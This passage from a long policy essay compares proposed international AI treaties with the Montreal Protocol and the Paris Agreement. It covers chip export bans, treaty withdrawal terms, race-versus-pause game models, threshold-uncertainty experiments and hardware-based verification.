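A fourth proposal begins with middle powers, countries that can neither compete seriously in a race to superintelligence nor persuade a superpower to stop. Eva B, one of its authors, describes it as a binding agreement among these countries that doesn't assume the superpowers will cooperate at first. The alternative, which the authors call a "Vassal's Wager", is for a middle power to ally with a superpower and hope that it will respect its ally's sovereignty after winning the race.

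Some middle powers could restrict the supply of advanced chips. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones, and Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom supply other essential parts or know-how. But a penalty against the United States or China invites retaliation from a much larger economy, a weakness Nordhaus's club shares while it is small. Several of these middle powers also depend on the United States for their defence. They would all need to join at the same time, because a country acting alone would bear the retaliation while the others enjoyed whatever safety it achieved.

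### Nuclear precedents rather than environmental ones

These proposals draw mostly on non-environmental treaties and institutions. O'Keefe draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and COCOM, through which Western countries withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe mentions no environmental treaty. Trager and colleagues also use the Financial Action Task Force, along with the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for every article, most of them from nuclear, chemical and naval arms control. They mention the Montreal Protocol once, as a treaty that led the United States to amend its domestic law, and cite neither Barrett nor Nordhaus.

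The AI treaty proposals share a mechanism with environmental economics but took it from elsewhere, which affects their design. COCOM, the Western embargo of the Cold War, was meant to keep technology from an adversary, and the Soviet Union could not end it by joining. The Montreal Protocol lifted its trade ban for any country that joined, because the ban was meant to bring countries in. An AI treaty that copied COCOM might slow outsiders down without giving them a reason to join.

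The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members help with civilian nuclear power. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left, and all four are widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built outside their treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, the treaty they imitate most would count as a failure. They acknowledge that precedents show only that such rules are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

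### Leaving an AI treaty

In an online discussion of what AI governance can learn from climate policy, Schwab argues that the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty, whereas the Montreal Protocol had trade measures against non-signatories. Schwab concludes that an AI treaty should penalise countries that opt out, for example by making market access depend on membership. This is close to Barrett's argument, though Schwab doesn't cite Barrett.

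Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties have almost the same exit clauses. A party to Paris could leave after three years, and a party to the Vienna Convention or its Montreal Protocol after four, in each case with a year's notice. No country has left either ozone treaty, while the United States has left Paris twice. The clauses are too similar to explain that difference, which is more likely due to the Montreal trade ban and the low cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

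Finke also cites neither Barrett nor Nordhaus, but draws a different lesson from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention committed countries to research and left the limits to a later protocol. Finke would limit AI training immediately and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits.

Finke's plan would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume development before the outsider's data centre was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

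A short notice period makes joining less risky, but each party knows the others could be racing again within four months. Finke assumes that little besides reputation would hold the great powers to the agreement. Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other parties could still attack its AI facilities later if it pursued superintelligence.

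Such terms might deter a country from joining. They would also be hard to enforce against a major power whose chips are on its own territory, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. A country that left would then lose its chips even if it refused to cooperate, but for as long as it stayed, it would have to trust its rival not to misuse the switch.

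### Would withholding chips work?

Restraint of dangerous AI would be a global public good, from which no country can be excluded, but suppliers can choose who gets their chips. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) notes that governments can count chips, track them and restrict their sale, unlike data or algorithms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and having few producers makes a trade ban more powerful, as with CFCs.

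Some chips will reach outsiders anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Outsiders can also rent computing over the internet. The MIRI draft would allow this if it is monitored, although members could forbid it.

A chip ban costs the countries that impose it more than Nordhaus's tariff would, because it brings in no revenue and the seller loses a customer. American experience suggests that this cost matters politically. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, recounts that critics, including the US semiconductor industry's trade association, complained that the rule was unenforceable and kept US companies out of important markets. A week before the rule was due to take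 effect in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace it.

An import ban might be easier to sustain. MIRI proposes that members refuse AI services from non-party countries. Companies in those countries could otherwise undercut members' AI companies, which pay for safety and monitoring. Members' AI companies would therefore have a reason to defend the ban, although their customers would pay more.

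How long a chip ban would constrain outsiders depends mainly on China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Even so, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. This shows that the chips can run a competitive model for customers, which is easier than training a new one.

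Better algorithms will also weaken the ban. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of training compute are usually too high.

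*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. By a rough calculation, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute could match the leader's present systems in about 18 months at that rate. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would take nearly two and a half years. Both estimates depend on the developer learning of the new methods, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Even so, a chip ban seems likely to delay a determined outsider by a few years at most.

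The ban could remain a good incentive to join even after it stopped preventing anyone from building dangerous systems. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and more efficient algorithms let a country do more with every chip it can buy. A country that only wants AI for its hospitals and factories would therefore lose a lot by staying outside.

But the incentive depends on outsiders having no other supplier of chips. O'Keefe admits that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and remained outside, since it could then supply other outsiders. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by including China from the start, but withholding chips would then put little pressure on its two most important members, because the United States designs most of the world's AI chips and China is learning to make its own.

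### The countries left outside

Baker's objection to any small coalition is that a malfunction or misuse of frontier AI could harm people everywhere, so a treaty written by the few countries that build it might lack the legitimacy to attract others later. MIRI accepts that outsiders could also do direct damage. Careful countries would slow down while reckless ones continued, researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and a party could secretly do forbidden work abroad. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, and the burden is heaviest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few parties to share it.

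Baker proposes starting small, keeping the treaty open to every country that accepts its rules, and committing the founders to making it global. The Montreal Protocol went further by exempting non-parties that met its limits from its penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but which China would be unlikely to accept as a party. Taiwan could accept inspections and declare itself bound without formally joining.

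MIRI answers the wider objection by arguing that the coalition can succeed without every country. The United States and China would pay for most of the early monitoring, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. Outsiders would be unable to replace their chips as they wore out. Members would share intelligence about suspicious projects, offer former AI developers other work, and forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere. If an outsider still came close to building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and finally destroy them.

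This is a reasonable answer for countries with few chips, which could hardly train a frontier model in secret. It is weaker for a nuclear-armed state, where an attack might start the kind of war the treaty is meant to make less likely. It also brings free-riding back. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says members would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against non-signatories, but would not have to enforce the ban against them. A country that bombed a foreign data centre would bear the cost and the risk of retaliation, while every other country would share the benefit.

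## Whether an AI treaty poses the same problem as an environmental one

A country that free-rides on a climate treaty does the members little harm beyond withholding its own emissions cuts, which is why three countries in Barrett's example keep cutting while 97 stay out. A country outside an AI treaty might also develop much stronger AI than the members and use it to dominate them economically or militarily. The members might resume their own development rather than take that chance, so a single outsider could end the treaty.

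*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats racing and free-riding as separate problems. Racers neglect safety because they fear falling behind, while free-riders leave the expense of safety to others. An AI treaty would face both. A country with no frontier AI that refuses to help pay for inspections is free-riding, much as it might on climate. A country that trains a forbidden model to get ahead of its rivals is racing. Climate policy involves some rivalry too, since American senators worried that Kyoto would drive industry abroad, but losing industry is less frightening than the military defeat a country might fear if it falls behind in AI.

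### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma. States hesitate to spend heavily on safety because they fear competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but races if it expects the other to race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions without defending them, and argue that anyone who accepts them should oppose a race.

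Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to retaliate, so China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before it was built. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, which is more likely if they hurry. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge might become too powerful for American democracy to restrain.

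This is a good reply to advocates of racing who ignore the dangers. But a government could accept the whole argument and still race against a rival that had paused, if it thought the prize was worth the risk. The argument also depends on a sudden leap in military power. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

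### Putting numbers on the choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing and pausing. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and their decisions depend on four variables:

- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything
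- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether anyone can.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose *C*. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often about 5%, but among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Those researchers were not asked about a race between two governments, so the 15% is an assumption.

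The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe is so damaging that both states pause. In "Trust", each pauses only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. In "Preemption", both race.

A simplified case shows how the last of these differs from Trust. Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is sure to win. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5.

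racing while the rival pauses: 0.85 − 0.15*C*

pausing is better if: 0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or *C* > 2.3

If the rival races, a state gets −0.15*C* by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing, so racing is better whatever the value of *C*. The table gives a state's payoffs for two values of *C*.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1: pause | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| *C* = 1: race | 0.70 | 0.275 |
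| *C* = 5: pause | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| *C* = 5: race | 0.10 | −0.325 |

When *C* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. When *C* is 5, it is a trust dilemma, because each state does best by copying the other. The game changes from one to the other when *C* is about 2.3, meaning that losing control is a little more than twice as bad as winning is good.

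The two games need different treaties. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival has paused only makes racing safer, so a treaty has to change the payoffs. With *C* at 1, a penalty worth more than 0.2 would make a state pause if its rival did. In the trust dilemma, a state does not want to race alone and needs only enough confidence that the other will pause. It should pause if it thinks the chance of that is above 52% when *C* is 5, or above 81% when *C* is 3. Inspections can provide that confidence without a trade penalty.

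The full model is more hopeful than the simplified case, because a state that races can still lose. These ranges of *C* follow from Roussel and colleagues' formulas for two equal states, using the settings they chose for their own illustrations:

| Setting | Both race | Each copies the other | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, winner takes everything | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
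| Moderate uncertainty, winner takes everything | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Low uncertainty, loser gets 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

When one state leads, the trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states paused or both raced. For any *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

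The results are also sensitive to the 15% risk from racing. If the risk were 5%, a state in the simplified case would prefer to pause alongside its rival only if *C* exceeded 9. If safety research went well during a long pause, racing would become less dangerous and therefore more tempting, and a trust dilemma could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, but they expect that in a longer game states would stop pausing once they had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead.

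### When states disagree about the danger

Governments act on their estimates of *C*, which may differ. Suppose one state puts it at 5 and the other at 1. The second will race whether or not the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Inspections can't help, because they would only confirm the first state's fears. The first state would have to persuade its rival that the danger is real, or penalise it for racing. Two states that both put *C* at 5 could still end up racing if each wrongly thought the other was unconcerned, but then frank talks might be enough. Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work, and this may be the most important thing missing from their model.

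They do argue that governments and the public are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order that AI developers share safety test results with the government. But President Trump rescinded that order, as Grey and Segerie point out, so an election could end a pause that depended on both governments staying worried.

### Danger thresholds

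Fear of a catastrophe can sustain a treaty if countries know exactly what would trigger the catastrophe. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models climate change that becomes catastrophic if emissions cuts fall short of a certain total. If every country knows the total, and the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of preventing it, no country wants to cause the shortfall. A treaty then only has to set each country's share of the cuts. Barrett compares this with the Montreal Protocol, in which trade restrictions, rather than the threat of catastrophe, turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. But if countries are unsure where the threshold lies, the prisoner's dilemma returns.

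Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this on 500 students in Germany, playing in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten tokens at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every token bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 tokens, while others knew only the range from which a computer would pick it after they had bought their tokens. Before buying, the students made non-binding pledges.

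| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, no group escaped.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a collapse once the range was wider than 15.8 tokens. Suppose a group is about to buy enough tokens to be completely safe, and one student considers buying one fewer. This would save €0.95, the token's price less the €0.05 it would have paid back. With a range of ten tokens, buying one fewer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the student buys the token. With a range of 20, the expected loss is €0.75, which is less than the saving,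 so the student keeps the money.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be harms cooperation much less. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that participants still cooperated despite it. This suggests that governments could cooperate on AI without knowing exactly how bad a disaster would be, provided they agreed on what would cause it.

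Nobody knows where dangerous AI capability begins. Inspectors can check compliance with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but there is no reason to think that a slightly larger training run would end in disaster. A developer that slightly exceeds the limit keeps most of the gain and shares the added risk with the whole world, like the student who saves €0.95. If Barrett's result carries over to AI, fear of disaster will not be enough to make countries comply with a treaty, and its members will need to add penalties.

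Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about who would win favours a pause, because it makes racing less rewarding. Uncertainty about where the danger begins works against one, since it lets each state hope that its next step will be safe.

Better tests of AI systems might narrow the range, but they would have to narrow it a lot to help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in which some groups received a warning halfway through. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had an average 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that stayed very uncertain. Warning groups of the threshold to within 30% of its expected value made no real difference (38%). Warning them to within 10% raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups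 of each kind, this could have been luck.

AI forecasting has been far less precise. Grey and Segerie recall that in 2021 professional forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%.

### How many countries matter

Having few countries able to build frontier AI should make cooperation easier. By Nordhaus's sum of squared shares, countries acting separately make about 12% of the efficient effort on climate change. Two equal countries that did all the harm and suffered all of it would make 50%. The figure would be lower for AI, because a disaster would also hurt countries that don't build frontier AI. If the two developers suffered 40% of the harm between them, each would consider only its own fifth of the total, and together they would make 20% of the efficient effort, which is still more than for climate change.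 Barrett's models also allow full cooperation among as many as three countries.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might be a "privileged group", meaning that they have enough resources and enough at stake to provide some AI safety whatever others do. But they warn that acting alone may also provoke rivals to race. The squared-shares measure leaves out this risk because it counts the harm a country suffers and not what it gains by getting ahead.

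Companies complicate the count of relevant actors. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and that international organisations are badly suited to including private companies. Climate treaties also depend on controlling private firms, so the difference is one of degree. A government that can license data centres has at least as much control over AI companies as it has over millions of drivers and farmers.

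### The least careful developer

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so protecting the climate depends on countries' total effort. AI safety may depend more on whoever takes the least care. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "weakest link" case and compare it to disease control, where an outbreak in one country can spread to all. They also describe a "single best-shot" case, in which one breakthrough, such as a way to prove that a system is safe, could protect everyone if it were shared.

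Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 40%. If nine of them eliminate their share, it falls to 5%, so a treaty without the tenth is still well worth having. Suppose instead that nine developers have a 1% risk each and the tenth has a 50% risk. The total is about 54%, and it falls only to 50% if the nine eliminate their share. The value of a partial treaty therefore depends on who stays out. Barrett's three-country treaty always does some good for the climate, but a similar AI treaty might barely reduce the risk of catastrophe.

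In the weakest-link case, a country can't free-ride by lowering its standards below everyone else's, because doing so reduces its own safety as much as theirs. If safety were all that mattered, countries would mostly need to agree on a standard and help the weakest to reach it, but they are tempted to go lower because they are also racing each other.

Sharing safety research would help the weakest, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that the same research often makes AI more capable. A better understanding of how a model works, for example, could help its developers both control and improve it. Countries leading in AI may therefore keep their best safety work to themselves, for fear of strengthening a rival.

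### No ready substitute

Grey and Segerie include alternative technologies among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol possible. No known substitute would give a country everything it hopes to get from superintelligence.

General AI may have a substitute for economic purposes. Katzke and Futerman think it plausible that several specialised AI systems, each better than people at its own task, could match the economic benefits of a general one. They also argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the AI that businesses use, so stopping it need not disrupt the economy. Specialised systems might satisfy a country that wants better medicines, but not one that wants a decisive military advantage. Their value as a substitute depends on their not providing that advantage.

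### Speed and hidden violations

The Montreal Protocol took 22 years to reach universal ratification. AI moves faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately. Grey and Segerie conclude that it may need new kinds of institutions. One benefit of AI's speed is that the leaders who take the risks may live to suffer the consequences, whereas much of the harm from climate change falls on later generations.

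Speed is most dangerous when combined with secrecy. Just Security expects that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, will be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would probably be impossible to keep secret because it would need so much infrastructure. They seem right about the largest training runs today, but better algorithms will reduce the number of chips a violator has to hide.

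Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate how good detection would have to be. They propose AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove how the chips had been used or prevent forbidden uses. In their model, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers, and losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. Cheating is worthwhile if

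value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the cheat wins > 1

If winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the treaty, and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a power should cheat only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold drops to 56%. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep a cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. They admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than their model suggests.

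Penalties strong enough to keep countries in an AI treaty might not stop them cheating, although Barrett holds that a threat that does the first will also do the second. A country that leaves openly warns its rivals, who can start developing again at once, whereas one that cheats in secret gets a head start while they hold back. Countries also can't penalize a violation they don't notice.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. It proposes this as a test for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. The time to respond could shrink during a pause if members kept buying chips to run existing systems, as the MIRI draft allows, because each would have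 more computing power to divert to a secret project.

Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in agreements that only monitor chips. If such an agreement collapsed, both powers could immediately redirect all their chips to forbidden work. Chips that enforced the rules themselves would make cheating harder, but a country that found a way around the controls could gain a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.
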